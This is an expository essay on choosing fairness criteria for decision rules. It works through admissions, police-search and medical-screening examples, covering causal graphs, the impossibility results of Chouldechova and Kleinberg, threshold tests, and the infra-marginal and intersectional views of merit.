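# Causal assumptions about society and the choice of a fairness criterion

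## Causal graphs and fairness criteria

A fairness criterion is a statistical test of whether a decision rule treats groups of people fairly. Employers, lenders, courts and universities use such rules, which range from an exam cut-off to a machine-learning model. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, and the same rule often meets some and fails others, so its defenders and critics can each cite one that supports their view. One way to choose among the criteria is to start from the causes of the differences between groups.

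Suppose a university receives 1,000 applications from each of two racial groups, and every applicant sits the same entrance test. In group 1, 500 applicants score high, compared with 200 in group 2. The university admits every high scorer and nobody else, so it admits 50 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 2. The same figures could have different causes. More applicants from group 1 may have chosen advanced courses that were equally open to everyone, in which case many people would find the rule acceptable. Group 2's schools may have offered no advanced courses, in which case the university is passing on an earlier disadvantage. Or the test itself may be slanted, with reading passages that assume experiences more common in group 1.

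Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, quotes the American testing profession's 2014 standards, according to which it is often unclear whether a gap in results comes from real differences between groups or from bias in the measurement, and it may well come from both. Suk argues that criteria based only on associations can detect a disparity but cannot explain it, even with unlimited data.

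The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex that may be the basis for unfair treatment. Measured merit, X, is the recorded qualifications or risk factors that a decision uses, here the test score. The outcome to be predicted, Y, is whether the student would pass the first year. The decision, D, is what the rule assigns to the person, here admission or rejection. Machine learning papers often write Ŷ for both the prediction of Y and the decision based on it, which hides the step from prediction to decision.

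Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, distinguish predicting a student's grades, which is a statistical problem, from assigning university places, which is a question of policy. If poverty and discrimination have lowered some students' grades, an accurate model will predict the lowered grades, but its accuracy does not show that the university should assign places by those predictions. Their further claim that accuracy need not be the main goal assumes that the past data are unfair, but the distinction between prediction and policy does not require that assumption.

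Y needs the same scrutiny as X. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Oneto and Chiappa, 2020) uses the example of police searches for contraband. If Y records whether a person carried contraband, a good predictor of Y helps identify who carries it. If Y records whether the police searched the person, a perfect predictor reproduces the officers' choices, including any lower threshold they applied for searching minorities.

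### Three shapes in a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Three small shapes make up every larger graph, and they differ in what happens when one holds a variable fixed by comparing only people with the same value of it.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, called a mediator. Stanford MSE 125's *Causal Inference I*, a set of course notes, gives the example test score → admission → earnings, in which admission is the mediator. Suppose a university admits 80 of 100 high scorers and 20 of 100 low scorers, and that half of those admitted and a quarter of those rejected end up in well-paid jobs, whatever their score. Then 45 of the high scorers end up well paid (40 admitted, 5 rejected), compared with 30 of the low scorers (10 admitted, 20 rejected). Among admitted students alone, half of each group is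 well paid, so the association between score and earnings disappears.

A common cause affects two variables. Family wealth buys both test preparation and professional connections, so the graph is test score ← wealth → earnings. Suppose 80 of 100 wealthy applicants and 20 of 100 poorer ones score high, and half of the wealthy and a quarter of the poorer applicants end up well paid, whatever their score. Then 45 per cent of high scorers and 30 per cent of low scorers are again well paid, and the gap again disappears among people of equal wealth. Wealth is a confounder here, but some fairness papers use that word loosely for a mediator. Foulds and colleagues, for example, call an applicant's choice of department a confounder, although it lies on the path from group to admission.

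The chain and the common cause have produced the same table, number for number. They part company under an intervention, which sets a variable from outside. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, describe it as a change to the graph: remove the arrows that point into the variable, give it the chosen value, and leave every other mechanism as it was. Say that free coaching lifts all 200 applicants to a high score. In the chain, 80 per cent of everyone now gets in (assuming the university has the places), and the share in well-paid jobs rises from 37.5 to 45 per cent. In the common-cause graph coaching cuts the arrow from wealth to score and touches nothing else:

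P(well paid | set score to high) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

This is the average of the rates at each level of wealth, weighted by how common each level is. Earnings have not changed, even though high scorers earned more in the original data.

Holding a common effect, or collider, fixed can instead create an association between its causes. Suppose 100 applicants include 50 high scorers and 50 good musicians, and the two talents are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 25 people. A university admits the 75 applicants who have at least one of the talents. Half of the 50 admitted high scorers are musicians, but all 25 admitted low scorers are. The two talents are therefore associated among admitted students, and anyone who studies only those students holds admission fixed, even if they don't intend to.

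The graph for the opening case is A → X → D. A has no direct arrow to D because the university looks only at the score. Free course choice, poor schools and a slanted test are different explanations for the arrow from A to X, and the graph doesn't show whether that arrow is fair. Chiappa and Isaac say that deciding this takes ethical and sociological judgement, and that a dataset alone may not be enough to decide it.

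### Four group criteria

Demographic parity requires the decision to be statistically independent of the protected attribute:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 2)

The university must admit the same share of each group. At 50 and 20 per cent, it does not.

Conditional parity asks for the same equality within each level of a variable L that someone holds to be legitimate:

P(D = 1 | L = l, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | L = l, A = 2), for every l

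If L is the test score, the university satisfies this exactly, since it admits all high scorers and no low scorers from either group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives two reasons for looking beyond the overall rates. A ranking may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with a relevant feature such as education, and a ranking that looks fair on average may still rank women below men with the same relevant features. The two criteria can give opposite results. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) cites the best-known example, graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the conclusion depended on whether one compared men and women overall or within each department.

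Equalized odds puts the outcome in the place of L:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among applicants who would pass, the chance of admission is the same in every group, and the same is true among applicants who would fail. The groups therefore have equal false negative rates (the share rejected among applicants who would pass) and equal false positive rates (the share admitted among applicants who would fail).

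Calibration reverses the question and starts from a score S:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 2), for every s

A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same outcome rate whatever their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the score to equal that rate, so that 80 per cent of the people who score 0.8 have the outcome. A yes-or-no decision can be treated as a score with two values. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a version of this called predictive parity, which requires the people above a cut-off to have the same outcome rate in both groups. A score with many values can be calibrated and still fail predictive parity, because the two groups may be distributed differently above the cut-off.

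### Why equalized odds and calibration conflict

Suppose that 80 per cent of high scorers and 20 per cent of low scorers would pass the first year, in both groups. The opening case then looks like this. (A real university would not know the outcomes of the people it rejected.)

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, all admitted | 500 | 200 |
| High scorers who would pass | 400 | 160 |
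| Low scorers, all rejected | 500 | 800 |
| Low scorers who would pass | 100 | 160 |
| All who would pass | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| All who would fail | 500 (50%) | 680 (68%) |

Calibration holds by construction, but equalized odds fails badly. Among applicants who would pass, the university admits 80 per cent of group 1 (400 of 500) and 50 per cent of group 2 (160 of 320). Among those who would fail, it admits 20 per cent of group 1 (100 of 500) and about 6 per cent of group 2 (40 of 680).

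The university could equalize the error rates with a lottery that treats the groups differently. It admits 250 of group 1's 500 high scorers. From group 2 it admits 148 of the 200 high scorers and 48 of the 800 low scorers. On average it then admits 40 per cent of would-be passers and 10 per cent of would-be failers in each group, which satisfies equalized odds. But 200 of the 250 students admitted from group 1 pass, or 80 per cent, against 128 of the 196 from group 2, or 65 per cent. The admission decision is therefore no longer calibrated, although the test score is as well calibrated as before. The lottery also violates conditional parity, since a high scorer's chance of a place is 50 per cent in group 1 and 74 per cent in group 2.

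No cleverer rule would escape this. Chouldechova derives an identity that ties the error rates to the base rate p, the share of a group with the outcome:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of positive decisions that are correct. Under the original rule, the formula gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group 1 and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.06 for group 2, which matches the counts above. If both groups have the same PPV but different p, their FPRs and FNRs cannot both match unless the rule makes no false positives or identifies nobody who has the outcome.

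Kleinberg and colleagues prove the parallel result for scores, and their argument is short enough to run on the same numbers. Let x be the average score of people who would fail and y the average score of people who would pass. If the score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number who pass, so the group's average score is p, and (1 − p)x + py = p. Now require x and y to be the same in both groups, which is a weaker demand than equalized odds for the score. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.32:

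0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.68x + 0.32y = 0.32

The first equation gives x = 1 − y, and substituting this into the second gives y = 1 and x = 0. Prediction is then perfect, since everyone who would pass scores 1 and everyone who would fail scores 0. The only other way to satisfy the conditions is to have equal base rates, which make the two equations identical. The paper also shows that a score can satisfy the conditions approximately only if the data are close to one of these two cases.

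The result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants medium or high risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova's identity shows that when these rates differ, scores that satisfy predictive parity must have some gap in their error rates.

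Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration and equalized odds. A calibrated score averages 0.5 in group 1 and 0.32 in group 2, so it cannot have the same distribution in both. A rule that, in each group, admitted 80 per cent of the people who would pass and 20 per cent of those who would fail would satisfy equalized odds, but it would admit 50 per cent of group 1 and 39 per cent of group 2. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) finds that, when base rates differ, only random selection satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

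### Grounds for choosing

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict between fairness criteria back to arguments over educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. It proves that, as long as the groups' data differ, a rule can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one. Adding criteria therefore cannot answer every complaint, and the choice between them has to rest on something other than the statistics.

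One possible basis for choosing a fairness criterion is how the decision will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, where an error locks up someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. This is sensible advice about who is harmed by mistakes, but it takes Y and the base rates as given. In the opening case, the complaint may be that 32 per cent is too low and that somebody is to blame for it.

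Chiappa and Isaac argue that the right fairness criterion depends on which causal paths from the sensitive attribute A to the outcome Y are unfair. If all of them are unfair, demographic parity is appropriate, because the decision should carry none of A's influence. If all of them are fair, equalized odds or calibration is appropriate. If even one is unfair, neither equalized odds nor calibration is appropriate, because a perfect predictor satisfies both while reproducing the unfair influence. In the case of COMPAS, they note that police patrol some neighbourhoods far more heavily than others, so part of the difference in recorded reoffending between racial groups may come from policing. On that view, neither of the criteria that ProPublica and Northpointe disputed was appropriate.

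Causal graphs also explain where the conflict between the criteria comes from. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) considers an ideal world in which the arrows judged unfair are removed from the graph, so that group affects neither merit nor outcome. Base rates are then equal, which is Kleinberg and colleagues' second exception, and the criteria no longer conflict. In the actual world, an admissions officer still has 500 high scorers from one group and 200 from the other.

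People also draw different graphs. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) shows that two people with different causal models can disagree about how far a decision violates the same criterion, because their models imply different probabilities. Suk sets two conditions for using causal graphs in testing. The arrows must be accurate, and anyone who calls a path permissible must justify that judgment on substantive and normative grounds. For the 500 and the 200, that means first finding out why the scores differ, and then defending a view about whether that reason should count.

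## The infra-marginal view: merit as the only proper cause of outcomes

One answer is to accept the 500 and the 200 as given. On this view, the university acts fairly if it holds every applicant to the same standard, even though one group meets it more often than the other. Fairness researchers call this the infra-marginal view, after a statistical problem that arises in using records of past decisions to test whether decision-makers held everyone to the same standard.

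### Averages and the margin

Suppose police officers may search a stopped driver if they suspect contraband, such as drugs or weapons. A benchmark test compares how often they search drivers in each group. It can mislead, because drivers in one group may give officers grounds for suspicion that the records don't show. The economist Gary Becker therefore proposed the outcome test, which compares how often the decisions succeed. If searches of minority drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching minority drivers on weaker evidence. With loans, the pattern is reversed. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank seems to be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants.

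Officers apply a double standard when the least suspicious driver they will search in one group is more suspicious than the least suspicious driver they will search in the other. These drivers are at the margin. The hit rate, the share of searches that succeed, averages over everyone searched, and most of those people are well past the margin. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, credit the legal scholar Ian Ayres with the first detailed discussion of the problem, in 2002. In their example, each white driver has either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver has either a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent, so 75 per cent of their searches of white drivers succeed and 50 per cent of their searches of black drivers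 do. The outcome test, which compares these rates, points to bias against black drivers, although officers applied the same threshold to every driver.

The outcome test can also miss real discrimination, as *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) notes. Suppose that officers stop 1,000 drivers from each of two groups and use different thresholds:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
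|---|---|---|
| Search threshold | 40% | 10% |
| Drivers searched | 100 at 50% risk | 100 at 20% risk, 100 at 80% risk |
| Searches that succeed | 50 | 20 + 80 = 100 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 50% |

The officers search a driver from group 2 with a 20 per cent risk, but they would not search a driver from group 1 with the same risk. The hit rates are still equal. If the officers had used the 40 per cent threshold for everyone, group 2's hit rate would have been 80 per cent.

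In this case the search rates (10 and 20 per cent) are a clue. But both tests can agree and still be wrong. Simoiu and colleagues describe two imaginary police forces with identical records. Each searches 71 per cent of red drivers and 64 per cent of blue drivers, and finds contraband in 39 per cent of the red searches and 44 per cent of the blue ones. Both tests point to discrimination against red drivers. One force does have a lower threshold for red drivers (30 per cent, against 35 for blue), but the other has a lower threshold for blue drivers (25 per cent, against 30 for red). The second force's blue drivers vary more in risk, so officers can leave the clearly innocent ones alone, and more of their searches find contraband.

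### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues respond by estimating the thresholds. Each racial group in each police department has three unknowns: the search threshold, the average risk among stopped drivers, and how widely that risk varies. The records contain only two numbers for each such group, the search rate and the hit rate. With four groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations.

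The threshold test closes the gap with assumptions. It models both the average and the spread of risk as a combination of one part that depends on race and another that depends on the department. This reduces the risk parameters from 800 to 206, or 606 parameters in total with the 400 thresholds. The test also assumes that risk within each group follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) and that officers search exactly the drivers whose risk exceeds the threshold.

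The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops that the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina made between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The 95 per cent intervals around the thresholds run from 14 to 16 per cent for white drivers and from 3 to 10 per cent for black drivers, so they don't overlap. The estimated threshold for Asian drivers is close to that for white drivers, although the outcome test alone would have suggested discrimination.

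The two older tests conflicted for black and white drivers in 42 of the 100 departments, including Raleigh. Officers there searched black drivers more often than white drivers (4 per cent against 2), but they also found contraband in more of those searches (16 per cent against 13), which on the outcome test means bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimates that officers searched black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6 per cent, and white drivers when it was at least 9 per cent, which means bias against black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues concede that it is hard to know which test is right. They favour their own partly because searches of black drivers in Raleigh were more likely to follow an officer's sight of suspected contraband, and such searches usually succeed. That would explain the higher hit rate without any bias against white drivers. They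 also argue that bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research, but this argument depends on that research being sound.

The gap between groups held up in several checks. When the researchers counted only searches based on probable cause, leaving out those that a driver's probation status might have triggered, the thresholds were 40 per cent for white drivers, 21 for Hispanic drivers and 8 for black drivers. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the test found almost no difference, as it should. But the data did not record which offence an officer suspected, and officers might reasonably accept weaker evidence for a more serious one. The paper also acknowledges that a search may be less of a burden on police in a heavily policed neighbourhood, which could justify a lower threshold there. A critic could reply that the police choose which neighbourhoods to patrol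 heavily, and that this choice must itself be justified.

### Tests with weaker assumptions

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, object that the threshold test depends on the exact form of its model. Their alternative, the robust outcome test, indicates discrimination against a group only when the benchmark test and the outcome test both do. They prove that such a finding is correct if the share of people at each level of risk who belong to a given group either always rises or always falls as risk rises.

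The 2024 preprint gives a short proof, shown here with loans. Under the assumption, the group with the higher overall repayment rate has a larger share of its members above any given threshold, and those members repay more often on average. Suppose a bank lends to group 1 less often than to group 0, and group 1's borrowers repay more often. Suppose also that the bank held group 1 to the same threshold or a lower one. If group 1 has the higher overall repayment rate, it would have received loans at least as often as group 0. If group 0 has the higher rate, group 1's borrowers would have repaid no more often than group 0's. Either result contradicts the first supposition, so the bank must have held group 1 to a higher threshold.

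The assumption excludes the case of the police force that set a lower threshold for blue drivers, because blue drivers in that example were relatively common at both very low and very high risk. The assumption holds approximately in the data that Gaebler and Goel examined on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test indicated discrimination against white people in about a third of the agencies. The Californian records were too incomplete to check the assumption directly, so the result relies on the assumption having held approximately in other police data. The test also does not measure the size of a double standard, and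 it often misses a moderate one when the groups' base rates differ greatly.

With richer records, researchers can estimate each person's risk directly. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) did this for 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 per cent of the black ones and 58 per cent of the Hispanic ones. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the gap grew to about 15 points, because the white pedestrians they stopped were more likely to be armed. To test the effect of missing information, the researchers deleted the 20 recorded circumstances behind each stop and measured how much the risk estimates changed. Errors of that size would still leave a gap of at least 7.5 points.

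The idea of a threshold also fits the New York data only loosely. Officers frisked more than 40 per cent of even the lowest-risk people. Among low-risk people, they frisked Hispanic people more often than black people, but among high-risk people, they frisked black people more often. Neither group faced a consistently stricter standard, so "the same standard for everyone" has no single meaning in that comparison.

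*Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* describes a test that does not require estimating risk. The test compares how often police search the same driver when they perceive the driver as Hispanic and when they perceive the driver as white.

### The argument for a single threshold

These tests are about whether a decision-maker used one threshold. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that one threshold is the right policy in the first place, at least where a decision affects only the person it concerns. Their example is screening for diabetes. Let c be the cost of a blood test to the patient, including time and discomfort, and let b be the benefit of early treatment to someone who has the disease. A person with risk r gains r × b − c on average from a test, so the test is worthwhile when

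r > c/b

If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, testing is worthwhile for anyone whose risk r of having the disease is above 2 per cent. Race does not change this threshold, although it may be evidence about r. Setting a higher threshold for one group would deny some of its members a worthwhile test, while setting a lower one would lead to some members being tested when the expected benefit is less than the cost.

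Applying the same risk threshold to everyone can violate parity. In American survey data, 11 per cent of Asian Americans and 9 per cent of white Americans have diabetes. Medical researchers have recommended screening people whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5 per cent, which would mean screening 81 per cent of Asian Americans and 69 per cent of white Americans. This fails demographic parity. It also fails equalized odds, since doctors would screen 79 per cent of the Asian Americans without diabetes and 67 per cent of the white Americans without it. To screen 75 per cent of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and lower it to 1 per cent for white Americans.

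A threshold of 1.5 per cent implies that treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of a test. Under parity, an Asian American with a 2 per cent risk would no longer be screened, although screening would bring a net gain of a third of the cost of a test (0.02 × 66.7 − 1 = 0.33). A white American with a 1.2 per cent risk would be screened at a net loss of a fifth of that cost (0.012 × 66.7 − 1 = −0.2). Parity makes both worse off and creates the kind of double standard that the threshold test is meant to detect. The lottery that gave the university equalized odds had the same effect, because it turned away high scorers from group 1 and admitted low scorers from group 2. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible pair of risk distributions, no policy that maximizes benefit satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates.

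Parity can hurt the group it is supposed to help. The same paper analyses a hospital programme with about 1,000 places for patients who are likely to have high medical costs. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs fills 205 places with black patients and reaches 758 people who turn out to have high costs. Equalizing false negative rates across races cuts these numbers to 113 and 747. Black patients in the data were more likely than white patients to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule already had a lower false negative rate for them, and equalizing the rates meant raising the threshold for them. Among women aged 25 to 34, parity instead increases the number of black patients in the programme.

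The argument is strong for diabetes because the person who bears the burden of a test is also the person who may benefit from it. In a police search, the driver bears the burden, while the public benefits if officers find a weapon. Blood tests are plentiful, but a university place given to one applicant is unavailable to another. The formula can still produce a threshold in these cases, but that threshold may not be best for each person, and someone has to justify imposing it on the people it disadvantages.

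### The infra-marginal ideal world

Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Fairness*, present the infra-marginal view as a causal picture of society. In this picture, the protected attribute (A) affects measured merit (X), which represents ability and therefore what a person deserves. In the ideal world, merit alone determines the outcome (D), so the arrows A → X and X → D remain and any direct arrow from A to D is removed.

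Suppose a prejudiced admissions officer rejects half of group 2's high scorers, so the university admits 500 applicants from group 1 and 100 from group 2. In the ideal world the officer's prejudice has no effect, and group 2 gets 200 places. The gap falls from 40 points to 30, and the remaining 30 points count as legitimate. The natural criterion is conditional parity with measured merit as the legitimate variable. Demographic parity would demand too much, since the university would have to remove those 30 points as well.

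Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, build a measure on this idea by comparing people from different groups who have similar values on a few features that everyone accepts as fair. The Apple Card, a credit card, inspired the measure. Its lending algorithm came under suspicion after Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported a credit limit ten times his wife's despite their similar finances. Such a gap could not occur in the infra-marginal ideal world, where only merit affects outcomes.

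The diagram does not define merit. If merit means the recorded qualifications apart from race, two patients of the same age and body mass index should get the same decision. If it means the best available estimate of risk, they may get different decisions, because Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and build. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a screening rule that ignores race and uses a nominal threshold of 1.5 per cent amounts to a threshold of about 1 per cent for white patients and 3 per cent for Asian patients. Applying a single threshold to everyone therefore sometimes requires an arrow from race to the decision, by way of the risk estimate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that using race this way has drawbacks, such as encouraging false beliefs about innate racial differences, and that the law sometimes forbids it.

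### The charge that the view assumes a level playing field

Islam and colleagues say that the infra-marginal principle "makes the implicit assumption that society is a fair, level playing field". They argue that the principle treats group differences in measured merit as legitimate grounds for different outcomes, and that these differences could be legitimate only if everyone had a fair chance to acquire merit. They reject that assumption because poverty, racism and unequal policing affect merit, which is the starting point of the intersectional view. They acknowledge that "infra-marginality" is a technical term and that they extend it to the philosophy they see behind it. Rahman and colleagues extend the term in the same way, and add that Ayres, and Simoiu and colleagues, "tacitly assume" that the disparities are fair.

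The charge does not apply to the statistical point, because hit rates fail to reveal thresholds whenever the groups' risks are distributed differently, whatever the cause. Simoiu and colleagues themselves suggest that discrimination may be a cause, since innocent minority drivers who expect unfair treatment may act as nervously as guilty ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Gaebler and Goel similarly suggest that, in one of their datasets, stopped white pedestrians were more likely to carry contraband because officers had discriminated when deciding whom to stop.

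The charge also does not fit the argument from diabetes. Even if poverty and discrimination caused the whole difference in risk between two groups, a patient with a 2 per cent risk would still benefit from a test that is worthwhile above 1.5 per cent. The single threshold is right for that patient because of the risk, whatever its cause. The cause is a reason to address poverty as well as test the patient.

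The charge has more force against the ideal world, because merit there is supposed to be what people deserve. What people deserve depends on how they came by their merit, but the infra-marginal ideal world leaves the arrow from A to X in place regardless. The charge also has force wherever a decision imposes a burden. In the example of the nervous drivers, suppose officers stop 1,000 drivers from each group, and 100 in each group carry contraband and act nervously. In group 1, 100 innocent drivers are also nervous. In group 2, 400 are, because they expect unfair treatment. A nervous driver has a 50 per cent chance of carrying contraband in group 1 and a 20 per cent chance in group 2. Officers with a single 10 per cent threshold search all the nervous drivers, including 11 per cent of group 1's innocent drivers (100 of 900) and 44 per cent of group 2's (400 of 900).

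By Simoiu and colleagues' definition, these searches involve no discrimination, and that is accurate about the officers. But because of past discrimination, innocent people in group 2 are four times as likely to be searched. The outcome test would indicate bias, since the hit rates are 50 and 20 per cent. It would be wrong about the officers' threshold, but it would detect an unequal burden that a test of thresholds is designed to exclude.

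### Where its defenders would correct for unfairness

Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't treat recorded outcomes as fair. They use the term label bias for a mismatch between what the decision-maker cares about and what the data record. Courts want to know whether a defendant would commit a crime, but the data show only arrests and convictions, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would correct this by changing the outcome being predicted, for example to arrests for violent crime, which seem less affected by racial bias than arrests for drug offences.

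The hospital programme has the same problem. Among patients with similar predicted costs, black patients were much more likely to have five or more chronic conditions, probably because worse access to health care had kept their spending down. A single threshold on predicted cost therefore favours healthier white patients over sicker black ones. The remedy is to predict illness instead of cost, an idea Corbett-Davies and colleagues take from an earlier study of the programme. Other settings have no such direct measure. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which adapts Gaebler and Goel's test to peer review, uses five later scholarly outcomes as proxies for a paper's quality and does not equate any of them with quality.

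A lender can also apply a single threshold to everyone and still be biased in its choice of information. Suppose black applicants for loans live mostly in postcodes with high default rates, and within each postcode black and white applicants default equally often. A bank that estimates risk from the postcode alone will have calibrated scores and can apply one threshold, yet it will turn away nearly all black applicants, including many it could identify as safe from its other records. Corbett-Davies and colleagues count this as discrimination and recommend using all the available information about risk.

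None of these corrections helps if the label is accurate and unfair conditions really did leave people less prepared. If group 2's schools offered no advanced courses, its low scorers may well be more likely to fail the first year, and a better measure of failure would confirm it. Here Corbett-Davies and colleagues would change the objective. A university that values both graduation and diversity can rank applicants by

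u = r + λ for members of the group it wants to admit more of, and u = r for everyone else

where r is the chance of graduating and λ is the weight on diversity. Suppose the university has only 600 places for its 700 high scorers, and use the 80 per cent chance of passing the first year as r. With λ at zero, all the high scorers tie, and a lottery would admit about 171 from group 2. With any λ above zero, the university admits all 200. It expects 480 of its students to pass in either case. Once λ exceeds 0.6, group 2's low scorers (0.2 + λ) rank above group 1's high scorers (0.8), and the university starts to give up passes in exchange for diversity.

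This departs from merit as the only proper cause of outcomes, and people whom their critics place in the infra-marginal camp recommend it. The US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the explicit use of race in admissions limits how far American universities can follow that recommendation. The formula does not determine how large λ should be. Someone who thinks group 2's schools caused the gap in scores has reason to set λ higher than someone who thinks the applicants chose easier courses would.

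## The intersectional view: merit as shaped by unequal conditions

Someone who blames group 2's schools for its lower scores rejects the infra-marginal view, because they believe the scores themselves result from unfair treatment. Fairness researchers call this alternative the intersectional view, after an idea from American legal scholarship.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, objected to what she called the single-axis framework of antidiscrimination law, which treated race and gender as mutually exclusive categories. In one of her cases, General Motors had hired no black women before 1964. When the company cut jobs by seniority in a later recession, every black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The court refused to consider race and sex together in the women's lawsuit. Because General Motors had hired white women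 during the years when it hired no black women, the court found no sex discrimination that the seniority rule could have perpetuated. It advised the women to join another lawsuit about race.

Figures for all women, or for all black workers, could have hidden what happened to black women. The seniority rule treated everyone alike but still passed on an exclusion from years earlier. Foulds and colleagues address the first problem by calling for fairness measures that compare every combination of protected attributes. They address the second by asking where differences in merit come from, and on that basis they criticize the infra-marginal view for assuming a level playing field.

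### The intersectional graph and its ideal world

Foulds and colleagues extend the infra-marginal graph, A → X → D, with variables that no dataset records directly. Potential is what a person could achieve if unfair conditions had not affected them. Disadvantage, or advantage, depends on a person's whole combination of protected attributes and on the systems of oppression around them. It affects everything downstream, including how closely people's abilities match their potential, so measured merit reflects both potential and disadvantage.

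Foulds and colleagues construct their ideal world by removing the arrows they regard as unfair, which leaves potential → D. The protected attribute is still in the graph, but no path connects it to the decision, whereas one does in the infra-marginal ideal world.

In the admissions case, suppose that both groups have the same potential and that poor schooling explains the whole gap. In the ideal world, 500 of group 2's 1,000 applicants would have scored high, instead of 200. If the university still had only 700 places, it would give 350 to each group. Removing the unfair arrow would therefore take 150 places from group 1, although none of its applicants had scored any worse.

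### An argument for parity in five premises

Foulds and colleagues move from this ideal world to demographic parity in one sentence, arguing that parity is typically desirable if potential does not differ much between groups. The full argument has five premises.

1. Unfair conditions lower the measured merit of some groups.
2. Potential is about equal across groups.
3. Decisions should follow potential.
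4. No legitimate route connects group to decision.
5. This decision is the right place to make the correction.

The middle three premises yield parity by arithmetic. Write U for potential. The share of group a that gets a positive decision is

P(D = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(D = 1 | U = u) × P(U = u | A = a), summed over all values u

If decisions depend only on potential, P(D = 1 | U = u) is the same in every group. If potential is also equally distributed, P(U = u | A = a) is the same in every group, so the share of each group with D = 1 must be equal. Unfair conditions explain why these shares are unequal now, and the last premise requires an individual decision-maker to produce the equal shares that a fairer world would have. Foulds and Pan make the same calculation in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, but with measured merit in place of potential. The shares then differ whenever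 merit is distributed differently across groups, which is the infra-marginal result.

An example from Foulds and colleagues shows how much a judgment of fairness depends on assumptions about society. Job applicants sit a standardized test, and an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 10 in one group and 12 in the other, so 31 per cent of the first group pass and 93 per cent of the second. Applicants in the first group are about ten times as likely to be rejected (69 per cent against 7). The measure ε is the logarithm of this ratio.

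Now attribute some share of the two-point gap to unfair conditions, and give those points back to everyone in the lower group.

| Share of the gap that is unfair | Points returned | Equivalent pass mark | Lower group's pass rate | Higher group's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.5 | 31% | 93% |
| Half | 1 | 9.5 | 69% | 93% |
| All | 2 | 8.5 | 93% | 93% |

The top row is the infra-marginal answer and the bottom row is demographic parity. The test scores are identical in all three rows, so they give no basis for choosing among them. Returning half the points narrows the 62-percentage-point gap between the groups by 38 percentage points, because many of the lower group's applicants score just below the cutoff.

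### How much unfair conditions take away

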